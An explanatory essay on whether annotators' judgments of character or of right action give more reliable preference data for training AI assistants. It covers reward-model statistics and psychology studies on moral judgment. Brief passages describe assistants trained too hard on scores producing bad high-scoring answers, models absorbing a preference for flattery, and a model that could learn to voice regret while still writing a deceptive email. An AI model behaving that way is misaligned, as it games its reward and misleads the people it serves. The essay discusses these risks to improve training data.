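# Are Judgments of Character More Reliable Annotation Data than Judgments of Right Action?

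## The two questions an annotator could be asked, and how reliability is measured

Companies that build AI assistants train them partly on human judgments. An annotator, a person paid to label or compare model responses, reads two answers to the same request and marks the better one. The developer collects many thousands of these choices, known as preference data, and trains the model to give the kind of answer annotators tend to prefer. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

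Many requests have a moral side, which makes "better" ambiguous. An annotator can give an act judgment, which is a verdict on whether a deed is right, wrong or permissible, or a character judgment, which is a verdict on the agent, such as how honest, kind or good a person the deed shows them to be.

Suppose a bookkeeper who has paid an invoice twice asks an assistant to write an email to the employer that blames the bank. Response A declines, says that lying to an employer is wrong and that careless people usually get caught, and offers nothing else. Response B sympathizes and advises admitting the mistake, but still writes a softened version of the email that blames the double payment on "a processing problem". An annotator asked which response was right has a good reason to choose A, because B gives the user a deceptive email. The same annotator might well choose B if asked which response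 shows better character, because B is patient and on the user's side, while A is cold and a little cruel.

Nothing forces that split. Someone who puts honesty at the center of good character will choose A both times. "Better character" folds honesty and kindness into one label and leaves the annotator to weigh them, just as "right" leaves them to weigh the deception against the user's need for help. And on plenty of pairs the two questions would give the same answer. A third response that refuses the lie, drafts a short honest email and reassures the bookkeeper would beat both A and B on either question. The choice of question matters for pairs like A and B, where the two verdicts can come apart. (On the person-centered account in psychology, people often judge acts mainly to learn what kind of person the agent is, so the two verdicts may be more entangled than they look.)

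Developers have tended to mix the two questions. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's paper on InstructGPT, includes the labeling instructions for its final evaluations. Annotators had to look for outputs that were helpful, truthful and harmless, which is mostly a matter of what the output does. But the examples of harmless behavior include treating people with kindness and respect, and in borderline cases annotators had to pick the output they would rather get from a "customer assistant who is trying to help you with this task", which is close to asking what sort of assistant is talking.

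Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (2022) mixes the two questions more openly. It used a language model in place of human annotators to compare responses for harmfulness. One of the prompts first asks which response is less harmful, then tells the model to choose what "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say". The first half concerns the act and the second half the agent, but the model returns one label for both. The researchers say they chose these principles in a "fairly ad hoc manner", so the wording is not evidence that either question works better.

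OpenAI's experience hints at one difficulty with judging acts by their results. Its annotators at first marked whether an output was potentially harmful, but the team dropped the question because it required too much speculation about how people would use the output. A question about character might avoid that problem, since the annotator can answer it from the text alone, but it might also require a different kind of guesswork.

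### From a label to a trained model

For InstructGPT, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors as annotators. They ranked four to nine responses to each prompt, and the team split each ranking into pairs, so a ranking of four responses gave six comparisons and a ranking of nine gave 36. The team then fitted a reward model, a second model that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number.

The fit usually relies on the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired contests. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the standard form. Suppose the reward model gives response A the score a and response B the score b. The probability that an annotator prefers A is then

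P(A over B) = exp(a) / (exp(a) + exp(b)) = 1 / (1 + exp(b − a))

where exp(a) is the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power a. The second version makes it plain that only the gap between the scores matters. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, a lead of 1 gives 0.73 and a lead of 2 gives 0.88, and adding ten to every score changes nothing.

To fit the scores, the developer computes a loss for each recorded choice:

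loss = −log P(chosen over rejected)

The loss is small when the reward model scores the chosen response well above the rejected one, and large when it scores the rejected one well above the chosen one. Training adjusts the reward model to reduce the average loss. If annotators prefer A to B in 80 percent of comparisons, the best fit scores A above B by the natural logarithm of 0.8/0.2, about 1.4.

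In the last step the assistant writes responses to a stock of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm shifts the assistant towards responses with higher scores. What it maximizes is

average score − β × (distance from the starting model)

The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the assistant's output probabilities have moved from where they began, and β sets the weight of the penalty on that movement. Developers add this penalty because the reward model only approximates what people want, and an assistant trained too hard to maximize its scores will produce bad responses that score well. Some methods train the assistant directly on the pairs, without a separate reward model, but the labels serve the same purpose.

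These formulas don't include the question the annotator answered. Annotators often mark the strength of their preference on a five-point or eight-point scale, but developers commonly keep only which response won, as Lambert describes. So a character question can change the assistant only by changing which response wins, or how consistently it wins.

### Measuring consistency

A reward model can learn from these records only if they reflect something stable. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, say the standard pipeline assumes that each annotator has a preference about the response, that the task captures it, and that pooling annotators recovers the true signal when they disagree. They doubt the first two assumptions in many cases because they found annotators who contradict themselves in two existing datasets.

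Test-retest reliability is how closely a rater's judgments of the same items match when the rater repeats them later. It has two known weaknesses. Holding the second session too soon inflates the score because people remember their first answers, and a change of mind counts as error even when the rater had a sound reason for it. Inter-rater agreement is how closely different raters' judgments of the same items match. Raters can be perfectly consistent over time and still never agree with each other, as would happen if two annotators held fixed and opposite views on whether anyone may ever lie to an employer.

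A framing effect is a change in judgment caused by different wording or order when the facts stay the same. In the classic case, which Ghafouri and colleagues cite, people choose differently when told of a "90% survival rate" than when told of a "10% mortality rate". In labeling, the simplest check is to swap the order of the two options and see whether the verdict changes.

The appropriate statistic for these comparisons depends on the form of the answers. For ratings on a scale, researchers often report the correlation coefficient, r, which runs from −1 to 1 and is high when responses rated highly in one set of ratings are also rated highly in the other. It is unaffected by constant differences between the sets. If one annotator rates three responses 2, 4 and 6 and another rates them 3, 5 and 7, the correlation is 1, even though the two gave every response a different rating.

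The intraclass correlation is the share of the total variation in the ratings that comes from differences between the things rated. If differences between responses contribute a variance of 4, and differences between raters plus random error contribute 6, the intraclass correlation is 4/10, or 0.4. Some versions require raters to agree on the actual number, so the one-point offset in the example above lowers the correlation. Other versions are not affected by it, so two studies that both report an "intraclass correlation" may have measured different things.

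For labels such as "right" and "wrong", the obvious measure is the percentage of items on which two raters agree, and it can mislead badly. Cohen's kappa corrects it for luck:

κ = (p − c) / (1 − c)

Here p is the share of items on which the raters agree, and c is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each rater uses each label. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

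Suppose two annotators each judge 100 responses, and each calls 90 acceptable and 10 wrong. They agree that 82 are acceptable and 2 are wrong, for 84 percent agreement. But two people assigning labels at random in those proportions would agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82 percent. Kappa is therefore (0.84 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.11. Either the annotators can hardly tell wrong responses from acceptable ones, or they mean different things by "wrong." If each had split the labels evenly, chance agreement would be 50 percent, and the same 84 percent agreement would give a kappa of 0.68.

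If most responses in a batch are permissible, annotators will often agree on permissibility by chance. Raw agreement will then be high for that question and will make a trait question that spreads the responses out look less reliable than it is.

A gap between raw agreement and kappa can have causes other than chance agreement. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 language models as judges against human labels on MT-Bench, a widely used set of compared answers. They report that a judge with 85 percent raw agreement has a kappa of about 0.48. Chance alone can hardly explain a drop that large, since 85 percent agreement on two equally used labels gives a kappa of 0.70. The raw figure excludes pairs that humans called ties, while the kappa apparently includes them, so ties probably account for a good part of the gap.

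Human annotators do not start from a high base either. OpenAI's training annotators agreed with each other 72.6 percent of the time, and Lodoen and Orchard (2025), in *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give 63 percent for Anthropic's. If the annotators had two options and used them equally often, those figures would correspond to kappas of about 0.45 and 0.26. (This is rough, since OpenAI let its annotators mark ties.)

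A developer can make up for unreliable raters by hiring more of them. The Spearman–Brown formula predicts how much it helps:

R = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

Here r is the reliability of a single rater, measured in practice by how strongly two raters correlate on the same items, k is the number of raters, and R is the reliability of their average. The two rough figures above can reasonably serve as values of r, because kappa equals the correlation when both raters split two labels evenly. Five annotators with r = 0.45 reach a combined reliability of 0.80. Five with r = 0.26 reach only 0.64, and twelve are needed to reach 0.80. Lambert estimates that one human comparison costs about a dollar or more. A question that raised r from 0.26 to 0.45 would therefore save seven labels, or about seven dollars or more, on every pair. That is a real gain, but paying for the extra labels would achieve the same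 reliability without changing the question.

The formula also shows how easily reliability figures from different studies can mislead when compared directly. When r is only 0.2, the average of 40 raters has a reliability of 0.91. If one study reports 0.91 for trait ratings averaged over 40 raters and another reports 0.4 between individual raters of acts, trait ratings may seem more reliable, even though a single trait rater is less reliable than a single act rater.

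Spearman–Brown assumes that all raters measure the same thing equally well and that their errors are independent. But annotators on one project read the same instructions and see the same polished sentences, and they often come from similar backgrounds. So they will sometimes make the same errors, which the formula counts as agreement.

### When everyone agrees and everyone is wrong

Reliability is the consistency of judgments, while validity is whether they measure what they are meant to measure. Suppose the bookkeeper asks how many days the bank allows for recalling a payment. One response gives the wrong number with complete confidence, and the other gives the correct number and suggests a call to the bank. Five annotators all choose the confident response, and all do so again a month later. Their judgments are perfectly consistent, but the label is wrong. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement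 Learning* (2026) treats this as a standing weakness of preference data, since annotators may reward confidence even when the answer is false.

Independent random errors shrink the gap between two Bradley–Terry scores, but the better response still scores higher as long as the errors are not too common. A shared bias, meaning an error that most raters make in the same direction, can give the worse response the higher score, and collecting more labels from similar people only makes that result look more certain.

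Norman and colleagues give the extreme example of a judge that always picks whichever response comes first. Its verdicts are worthless, but it has perfect test-retest reliability. Two of the models they tested showed a weaker form of this problem, repeating their own verdicts with a reliability of at least 0.95 while favoring one position more than 60 percent of the time. Human errors can be harder to detect. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that an annotator who takes "helpful" to mean "informative", when the developer meant something broader, will pass every consistency check and still measure the wrong thing.

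Character questions are vulnerable to one version of this failure, the halo effect, in which a general liking or dislike affects ratings of specific traits. Five annotators might all rate Response B the more honest of the two because its warmth makes them like it, even though it contains the deceptive email. Any measure of reliability alone would count their agreement in favor of character judgments. Act questions are also open to shared errors, for instance when every annotator applies the same mistaken rule about what an employee owes an employer.

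The recall period can be checked against a fact, but most moral labels have no answer key, so researchers have to test their validity indirectly. They can check whether a response rated "honest" contains a falsehood, whether the verdict predicts what the annotator would choose in practice, or whether it fits the annotator's other views.

A question that annotators answer more consistently would help most if their errors are mainly noise rather than bias. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human preference data are "high-noise and low-bias" and labels from AI models are the reverse. If that holds, such a question would directly address the main problem with human labels. But this is only a rule of thumb, and Lambert's book also lists biases that pass from annotators into models, including preferences for long answers and flattery.

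### What would count as an answer

Developers could ask annotators what a response reveals about character instead of whether it was right. A clean test of whether this gives better training data would have comparable annotators judge the same pairs on the same scale, with only the question changed. Researchers would then compare test-retest reliability, chance-corrected agreement between single raters, and the size of framing effects. Finally, they would train one model on each set of labels.

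*Re-Examining Human Annotations for Interpretable NLP* (2022) already used part of that design. It assigned three annotators to each of several differently worded instructions, then computed kappa both among annotators with the same instruction and between annotators with different ones. With questions about acts and characters, the between-instruction kappa would show how often the two questions yield different labels. If it were about as high as the within-instruction kappa, the choice of question would hardly matter.

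In their study, vague instructions also produced much more variable labels, and adding worked examples did not fix this. Lodoen and Orchard note that unclear instructions can bias feedback as well as degrade it. "Which response is more honest?" is much more specific than "which response is right?", so if it produces more reliable labels, the reason might be its specific wording rather than its focus on character. A fairer comparison would use an equally specific question about the act, such as "which response does more to mislead the employer?"

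The case for character labels would be strong if they were more consistent than act labels in matched comparisons of this kind, if the advantage remained after checking for halo effects, and if models trained on them behaved better in situations the annotators never saw. It would be weak if the advantage disappeared once both questions used the same scale and equally precise words, or if annotators agreed about character mainly because they all liked the same tone. Act labels could also turn out to be more consistent.

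Psychologists have seldom collected both kinds of judgment on the same material. Much of the evidence therefore comes from separate studies of traits and of moral dilemmas, which use different vignettes (short written scenarios that participants judge), scales and delays before the retest. Any of these differences could produce a gap in reliability by itself, so a comparison across studies deserves much less weight than one that keeps the vignettes, scale and delay the same.

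## Experiments that ask about the act and the person separately

A few psychologists have asked people about the act and the person separately, mostly to show that the answers can differ. Many of their experiments test the person-centered account of moral judgment. That account also provides the best theoretical reason to expect character questions to produce more consistent labels, although its proponents developed it for a different purpose.

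### The person-centered account

*A Person-Centered Approach to Moral Judgment* (Uhlmann, Pizarro and Diermeier, 2015) argues that when people make a moral evaluation, they are often asking whether a person is good or bad rather than whether an act is right or wrong. It builds on an early version of the account that Pizarro and Tannenbaum published in 2011. On this account, the act matters largely as evidence of the person's character. Knowing who is honest and who cares about others helps people decide whom to cooperate with. An act that reveals a lot about someone's character can therefore provoke a stronger reaction than a more harmful act that reveals little.

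The idea borrows from virtue ethics. Psychologists who study morality have mostly started from two theories about acts: consequentialism, in which an act is right if it produces the best outcome, and deontology, in which an act is right if it follows certain rules and duties. Virtue ethics, which goes back to Aristotle, starts with the person and the traits that make someone good. Uhlmann and colleagues think most people are "intuitive virtue theorists". This describes how people judge, so it could be true even if virtue ethics were a poor guide to how they should judge.

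On this account, some acts are much more informative than others. A theft reveals more about a person than a donation does, because people give to charity for many reasons, including to look good. Rare or extreme acts, acts that require personal sacrifice, and quick decisions are also highly informative. People most want to know whether someone has integrity and empathy.

Uhlmann and colleagues make no prediction about reliability, but their account could be used to argue that judgments of character are more reliable than judgments of action. They quote Hume's remark that actions are "temporary and perishing", in contrast to whatever is durable in a person. If annotators are judging something durable, they may give the same answer a month later. Annotators would also be using a well-practiced skill, since people infer traits spontaneously, from early in life and in many cultures.

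This argument has a hole in it. A trait can last for decades while other people's guesses about it change from week to week. An annotator usually sees a single response and has to infer a trait from it, and that extra step is one more place to go wrong. People also practice plenty of skills daily without becoming consistent at them. (Some psychologists doubt that people have stable moral traits in the first place.)

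The account also implies that act judgments already contain a good deal of character judgment. Uhlmann and colleagues describe an experiment by Alicke about a driver who has an accident while speeding home. Participants were more likely to see the driver as the cause if he was hurrying to hide cocaine than if he was hurrying to hide a present. In another experiment, participants remembered a restaurant bill as larger when the customer had deliberately left without paying than when he had forgotten to pay. Participants also judged the act of defacing a picture of Martin Luther King Jr. more harshly when researchers first got them to think about the character of the man who did it.

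Uhlmann and colleagues defend many of these effects as reasonable because people are trying to find out who is good and who is bad. An annotator asked whether an email misleads an employer has a different job, and letting the writer's likeability affect the answer is a mistake. If the person-centered account is right, a developer can't keep character out of the labels just by asking about the act.

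Other psychologists give character a less central place. *Moral Judgments* (Malle, 2021) sorts moral judgments into four classes. Evaluations rate something as good or bad, and can be about almost anything. Norm judgments state what is permitted, required or forbidden. Wrongness judgments pick out intentional violations of a moral norm, and blame judgments concern how much blame the agent deserves. Malle discusses moral character separately, along with punishment, under the heading "Almost Moral Judgments". This fits his definition of a moral judgment as a response to a norm violation, since people can form a view of someone's character when no norm has been violated.

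Malle's review also gives a reason to expect judgments of acts to be more stable than judgments of people. In an experiment by Linke, people judged the theft of $1,000 worth of clothing by their mother, a classmate or a foreigner. Ratings of how bad the theft was depended on who the thief was, but ratings of how morally wrong it was did not. Malle suggests that people may judge wrongness by the type of action, largely regardless of who performs it. If so, wrongness judgments might stay the same in situations where judgments of the person would change.

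### Lesser wrongs by worse people

The best-known case of a split between the two judgments comes from Tannenbaum, Uhlmann and Diermeier (2011), in *Moral signals, public outrage, and immaterial harms*. In Study 1a, 68 undergraduates read about two men who had each learned that his girlfriend was unfaithful. One beat up his girlfriend, and the other beat up his girlfriend's cat. Participants compared the men on seven-point scales, where answers below 4 pointed to the man who beat the woman and answers above 4 to the man who beat the cat. The average was 3.04 when they were asked whose actions were more immoral, so they judged the attack on the woman to be worse. But the average was 4.47 on eight questions about character, such as which man was more sadistic, so they judged the man who beat the cat to have the worse character. About three quarters of the participants showed this split.

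Participants also thought beating a cat was the rarer act, and people tend to draw stronger conclusions from rare behavior. Tannenbaum and colleagues therefore controlled for perceived rarity, and the split remained.

Comparing the two men side by side might have encouraged participants to look for a contrast, so in Study 1b the team randomly assigned 273 adults to judge either the act or the character of only one man. They used a scale from 0 to 100, where higher numbers were worse. Participants rated the attack on the woman as a worse act than the attack on the cat (80 versus 73), but they rated the character of the man who beat the cat as worse than that of the man who beat the woman (61 versus 51). The differences were 0.35 standard deviations for acts and 0.50 for character (Cohen's d).

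The comparison is fairly well matched because the vignettes and scale stayed the same and different people answered each question. This kind of difference would matter for preference data, because which option people rated worse depended on the question.

But the character questions were narrow. Tannenbaum and colleagues define a character judgment as a verdict on someone's overall moral worth, yet in Study 1b they asked how sadistic and cruel the man was, and how likely he was to have normal human feelings. These questions are mainly about empathy. Someone could easily think the man who beat the cat was more sadistic but the man who beat the woman was the worse person overall. The act questions, about blame, punishment and immorality, were much broader. So the experiment shows that people separate the wrongness of an act from the cruelty it reveals, which is a slightly weaker finding than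 that they separate it from character as a whole.

Study 1b also contains some incidental evidence on reliability, which does not suggest that character judgments are more reliable. Cronbach's alpha, which is higher when answers to a set of questions correlate more strongly, was 0.86 for the act questions and 0.73 for the character questions. The standard deviations across participants were 18 and 22 points for the two acts and about 21 for both characters, so people disagreed about equally in each case. This evidence is weak because the act ratings were closer to the top of the scale, which probably reduced their spread, and nobody answered the questions a second time.

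Uhlmann and colleagues review similar experiments that asked a broader question about character. Participants thought it less immoral to mutter a racial slur about a coworker than to assault the coworker, but they took the slur as a stronger sign of poor character overall, even though nobody had heard it. They also thought having sex with a chicken carcass was less immoral than stealing one, but more revealing of character. Uhlmann and Zhu's explanation is that act judgments depend relatively more on how much harm was done, and character judgments on whether the behavior reflects desirable traits.

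Participants were also more often at a loss to justify their verdicts on offensive but harmless acts than on harmful ones. When they judged the person instead, they were more often at a loss if the act was harmful. This could be useful in annotation, because a label is easier to check if the annotator can give a reason for it, but people can give excellent reasons for a verdict and still reverse it a week later.

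In another experiment by Tannenbaum and colleagues, participants hiring a chief executive preferred to pay one candidate an extra $1 million rather than hire a rival who had asked for a $40,000 marble table. They took the request as a sign of poor integrity. Similarly, an annotator asked about character might reject an otherwise excellent answer because of one condescending sentence. Whether that makes the label better depends on whether the sentence predicts how the assistant will behave elsewhere, and people's confidence that it does is weak evidence.

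### Right decisions and suspect motives

Conversely, people can approve of an act and think less of the person for it. Uhlmann and colleagues summarize several experiments on this that Uhlmann, Zhu and Tannenbaum ran in 2013. Participants felt that throwing an injured man off a sinking lifeboat to save the other passengers was morally correct. But they suspected that passengers who did it were trying to save themselves, and rated their character lower.

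In a second scenario, a hospital administrator could pay for one boy's operation or buy equipment that would save many future patients. Participants praised the decision to buy the equipment, but thought the administrator who made it was deficient in character, apparently because he seemed to lack empathy. They also rated him a better leader than an administrator who saved the boy.

The leadership rating suggests that what counts as good character depends on the role people have in mind, which is a practical problem for character labels. If one annotator pictures an AI assistant as a friend and another pictures it as a professional adviser, they could disagree about whether a blunt answer shows good character even if they agree about everything in the answer. A developer could fix this by specifying the role, as OpenAI partly did when it told its annotators to imagine a customer assistant.

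Motives explain a lot of these results. Critcher, Inbar and Pizarro (2012), in *How Quick Decisions Illuminate Moral Character*, tested an indirect clue to motive, the time someone takes to decide. In their first experiment, 119 people read about two men who each found a wallet full of cash. Justin decided quickly, while Nate deliberated at length. Participants thought Justin had the worse character when both men kept the money, and the better character when both handed the wallets in.

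A second experiment, with 553 students, concerned a poor mother whose wealthy employer offers to triple her salary if he can adopt her son. The employer's intentions towards the boy seem sinister. Participants judged the mother more harshly for accepting after three seconds than after three days. They judged her slightly better for refusing quickly, though this difference was small enough to be chance. Critcher and colleagues attribute the pattern to certainty, because a fast decision suggests that no competing motive held the person back.

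They asked only about character, so it is unclear whether speed would also have changed verdicts on the act. An AI response has no deliberation time for an annotator to interpret this way, but hedging and apologies might well look like hesitation. If so, character labels would reflect a feature of style.

In *Is it good to feel bad about littering?*, Schwartz and Inbar (2023) asked the same people to judge both the act and the person. They wrote vignettes about 16 minor, everyday transgressions, such as speeding, gossiping and eating meat. In one version of the littering vignette, Kyle occasionally litters. In another he litters "although he believes that it is wrong to do so", and in a third he litters and does not believe it is wrong. Participants rated how wrong and how immoral it was for Kyle to litter, then whether he was a good person and had good moral standards, all on seven-point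 scales.

Participants rated Kyle's act as worse but his character as better when he believed that littering was wrong. In the second study, which had 391 participants, this belief raised ratings of wrongness by 0.15 points and ratings of character by 0.36, compared with the version that didn't mention his beliefs. When he saw nothing wrong with littering, his character rating fell by 0.22 points and the rating of the act barely changed. The same pattern appeared in the first study, with 302 participants, and in the third, where 1,092 people each read a single vignette. The effects are small but consistent, and the researchers preregistered the main analyses of the second and third studies, publishing their plan before collecting the data.

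The explanation again involves motives. Participants assumed that someone who disapproves of his own littering wishes he didn't do it, and this assumption statistically accounted for the whole effect on character judgments. They seem to have judged the act more harshly because they think people shouldn't act against their own moral beliefs.

The same thing could happen with an AI assistant. Suppose the assistant that drafted the bookkeeper's misleading email had added that it wasn't really comfortable hiding the mistake. If annotators treated it as they treated Kyle, the added sentence would improve the response's character label and worsen its act label, even though the email was just as deceptive. A model trained on the character labels could learn to express regret and still write the email.

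Schwartz and Inbar's data also allow an unusually close comparison of the consistency of act and character judgments, because the people, vignettes, session and number of scale points were the same for both. In the second study, Cronbach's alpha was 0.92 for the two act questions and 0.90 for the two character questions. In the third, the values were 0.93 and 0.90, so the two kinds of judgment were about equally consistent in both studies. This shows only that people gave similar answers to two similar questions within a minute or so, not whether they would repeat those answers later or agree with each other.

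Murray, Jiménez-Leal and Amaya found in *Within your rights* that act judgments do not all relate to character in the same way. They studied things people are entitled to do but perhaps shouldn't. In one vignette, an airline has separated two newlyweds, and a passenger refuses to switch seats so they can sit together. Participants tended to call such behavior both wrong and permissible.

In Murray and colleagues' fourth experiment, 256 people rated each behavior on several scales, including whether it was the kind of thing a good or a bad person would do. The researchers used regression to estimate how one rating changed with another when the remaining ratings were held fixed. Ratings of character predicted whether people called the behavior right or wrong, with a coefficient of 7.50 and a 95 percent confidence interval from 5.47 to 9.52. For permissibility, the coefficient was only 1.48,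 and the interval, from −0.94 to 3.90, included zero. In an earlier experiment, by contrast, beliefs about what the person had a right to do predicted permissibility but not wrongness.

These are correlations, so they can't show whether people call an act wrong because it reveals bad character or infer bad character because the act is wrong. The model for permissibility also included the ratings of wrongness. The small coefficient therefore means that character added little once wrongness was known, and the two could still be related through it. Even so, the result matters for anyone writing an act question. "Is this wrong?" may bring in much of the annotator's view of character, while "is this permissible?" brings in less. (Several other researchers have found that the choice among such act terms makes little difference.)

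### When both questions get the same answer

The experiments so far mostly used situations that researchers chose because they expected judgments of the act and the person to differ. In ordinary cases the difference can disappear. Uhlmann and colleagues themselves mention a study in which people judged short selling and short sellers almost identically.

Kim, Theriault and colleagues (2022) ran the largest comparison, in *Reframing of moral dilemmas reveals an unexpected “positivity bias” in updating*. They studied how people change their minds when they learn a new motive for something a person did, and whether it matters if the question is about the act or the person. They wrote or adapted 24 scenarios, some of them from the 2013 work on right acts by suspect people. In one, Gregory, a fishing captain, decides not to buy new nets that would kill fewer dolphins. Some participants first learned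 that the cost would have forced him to lay off much of his crew. Others first learned that he sells dolphin fins on the black market. After an initial rating, participants learned either the other motive or something irrelevant, then gave a second rating.

Kim and colleagues randomly assigned each participant to answer either "Are Gregory's actions moral?" or "Is Gregory a moral person?" for every scenario, with the name changed to suit. Both questions used a scale from 1 (not at all) to 7 (completely). This is very close to the clean test needed for annotation, because the scenarios, scale and timing were the same and both questions used the word "moral".

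In Study 1, 59 people judged acts and 63 judged persons. The researchers found no statistically significant difference between the two groups in any of the six conditions, which covered the two initial motives and the four possible sequences. A follow-up with 121 people gave the same result. The largest gaps were d = 0.17 in the first sample and 0.21 in the second, both when participants read a selfish motive and then something irrelevant.

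Study 2 was a preregistered replication with 549 people, 276 judging acts and 273 judging persons. Its main hypotheses concerned how people revise their views, not the act–person contrast. This time one of the six differences was significant, in the same condition as before, but it was a tiny 0.24 points on the seven-point scale (d = 0.10). Its direction is also uncertain, because the article gives averages of 2.99 for acts and 2.75 for persons, while the separate analyses in the supplement list almost the same two numbers with the labels reversed.

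When participants in Study 2 had read only the initial story, the gap between the act and person questions was 0.04 points for the more sympathetic motives and 0.06 for the selfish ones. The margins of error make an average gap of more than about 0.2 points unlikely in either case, so the result limits how large any difference could be. Kim and colleagues considered the difference so small that they dropped the act question from their third study.

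The shared word "moral" probably explains part of why Kim and colleagues found almost nothing when Tannenbaum and colleagues found a reversal. People who hear "moral" in both questions may give one overall verdict, whereas "how sadistic is this person?" is about a more specific trait. The scenarios also differ. Kim and colleagues varied the agent's motive, which affects judgments of both acts and persons, while the cat and girlfriend scenarios contrast harm with cruelty. Averages over 24 scenarios can also hide differences between the two questions. If the person looked worse than the act in twelve scenarios and better in the other twelve, the two averages could be identical even though the answers differed in every scenario.

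Developers who replace "Was this response moral?" with "Does this response show a moral character?" may see very little change in their labels. To get character labels that differ from act labels, they will probably have to ask about named traits, and a fair comparison will then need equally specific act questions.

Kim and colleagues' design also allows a rough matched comparison of order effects. People who learned the selfish motive last gave different final ratings from people who learned it first, even though both groups had the same information by then. In Study 2 the difference was 0.82 points for one question and 0.91 for the other. Whichever question each number belongs to, the order of the facts affected both about equally.

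### Do the differences replicate, and would they matter for reliability?

Landy and Uhlmann have argued that person-centered findings replicate well. Uhlmann helped run many of the original experiments, so their assessment is not independent, but the studies above give it some support. The reversal with the cat held when the design changed from side-by-side comparison to separate groups, and Schwartz and Inbar found their pattern three times. In both cases, though, the original team ran the repetitions and reused much of the same material.

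Earlier studies found that people place more trust in someone who refuses to sacrifice one person to save several than in someone who would make the sacrifice. In 2023, Bostyn and colleagues tested this well-known result across a wider range of dilemmas and found that it depended heavily on participants' own moral preferences. Participants tended to trust people who shared their view of the sacrifice. If annotators judge character partly by whether the agent shares their views, then asking them about character won't remove their disagreements about right and wrong from the data.

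Together, the experiments are good evidence that the two questions can measure different things, at least when the character question names a trait or the situation separates harm from motive. They provide very little evidence about which question gives more reliable answers, because nearly all of them compare averages. Four annotators who each give a response a 4 have the same average as two who give it a 1 and two who give it a 7, but the first group agrees completely and the second is evenly split. Even if one question's average were higher by the same amount for every response, that gap would not make either question more reliable.

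Kim and colleagues have made their data public, and each participant rated 24 scenarios. Researchers could use these data to calculate how closely individual raters agree about acts and about persons, on the same scenarios and scale, without running a new experiment. Measuring test-retest reliability would be harder because it would require bringing the participants back.

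## Whether people give the same judgment when asked again

None of the experiments on acts and persons retested people on the same question on another day. A verdict that an annotator would reverse a week later is a poor training label, whether it concerns the act or the agent. A handful of other studies have tested whether people's judgments of acts stay the same, but there is much less such research on judgments of character.

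### The same dilemmas a week later

Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong knew of only one earlier study that had directly tested whether moral judgments are stable over time, so they ran a larger one, reported in *How Stable are Moral Judgments?* (2022). Participants judged an act in each of six sacrificial dilemmas, stories in which killing one person would save several others. In one, a visitor to a chemical plant can press a switch to divert poisonous gas from a room with five workers into a room with one. Participants rated whether the visitor should press the switch on a scale from 1 (definitely should) to 7 (definitely should not), with 4 labeled "Neither".

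The researchers recruited 461 people online, most of them British, and invited them back six to eight days later to rate the same dilemmas. The characters had new names the second time, to make the stories harder to recognize. After dropouts and failed attention checks, 288 participants remained.

| Dilemma | Test-retest r | Ratings that changed | Ratings that crossed the midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
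| Divert gas towards one worker | 0.55 | 56% | 20% |
| Kill a patient and use the organs | 0.61 | 30% | 8% |
| Attract a shark towards one swimmer | 0.62 | 55% | 16% |
| Kill one hostage so the others can escape | 0.66 | 55% | 16% |
| Push a man off a footbridge to stop a railroad car | 0.72 | 48% | 10% |
| Smother a crying baby to hide from soldiers | 0.74 | 51% | 12% |
| Average | 0.66 | 49% | 14% |

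About half of the ratings changed, typically by two points. Changes of that size often don't alter the verdict, but 14 percent of ratings crossed the midpoint, meaning the same person said one week that the agent should act and the other week that the agent shouldn't. The average reversal covered 3.6 points, so few of these people were choosing answers close to "Neither" both times. Another 11 percent of ratings moved onto the midpoint or off it.

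Nothing in the stories had changed except the names, so two opposite verdicts can't both be correct. If there is a right answer to each dilemma, at least 7 percent of the verdicts were wrong, whatever the right answers are. This is one of the few cases where a reliability figure supports a definite conclusion about validity, but it gives only a minimum because it doesn't count people who gave the same wrong verdict both times.

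The organ dilemma has the second-lowest correlation in the table but by far the fewest reversed verdicts, probably because most people firmly reject killing the patient. When nearly everyone gives a similar rating, a few large changes are enough to lower the correlation sharply. For a developer who keeps only which response won, the share of reversed verdicts is more useful than the correlation.

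About 54 percent of participants reversed their verdict on at least one dilemma, but only about 5 percent did so on three or more, so a developer couldn't fix the inconsistency by dismissing a few careless annotators.

### One answer or an average

The earlier study reached a much more optimistic conclusion from what looks like the same result. Helzer and colleagues (2017), in *Once a Utilitarian, Consistently a Utilitarian?*, tested 122 adults in two sessions and concluded that moral judgments are robustly consistent. According to Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong, participants said yes or no to the sacrifice in five dilemmas, and again at least eight days later. The correlation between the sessions was 0.66.

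Helzer and colleagues averaged each person's answers over the five dilemmas, then correlated the averages. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong calculated a correlation for each dilemma, then averaged the correlations. The two results match mostly by coincidence, although Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong say that theirs replicates the earlier one.

To see why, suppose an answer depends on the person's general willingness to sacrifice one to save many, a stable opinion about that particular dilemma, and noise that is different every time. Call the variances of these g, s and e, and assume they are the same for every dilemma. The test-retest correlations are then

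one dilemma: r = (g + s) / (g + s + e)

average of five: r = (g + s/5) / (g + s/5 + e/5)

Averaging across dilemmas reduces the noise, but it also reduces the differences in people's opinions about particular dilemmas, so how much it raises the correlation depends on the relative sizes of g and s. If people have only a general willingness and no separate opinions about each dilemma (s = 0), the second formula reduces to Spearman–Brown, and a correlation of 0.66 for the average implies 0.28 for a single dilemma. If their answers to different dilemmas are unrelated (g = 0), averaging doesn't raise the correlation, and the single-dilemma figure is also 0.66. The single-dilemma figure for Helzer and colleagues' participants is somewhere between 0.28 and 0.66. By the same reasoning, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong would have found a correlation between 0.66 and 0.91 if they had first averaged five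 dilemmas like theirs.

Both conclusions can be right, because people keep roughly the same general outlook from one week to the next but still change a fair number of their answers to particular questions. The stability of single answers matters for preference labels, since a label is supposed to describe the response, while an average over dilemmas describes the person judging.

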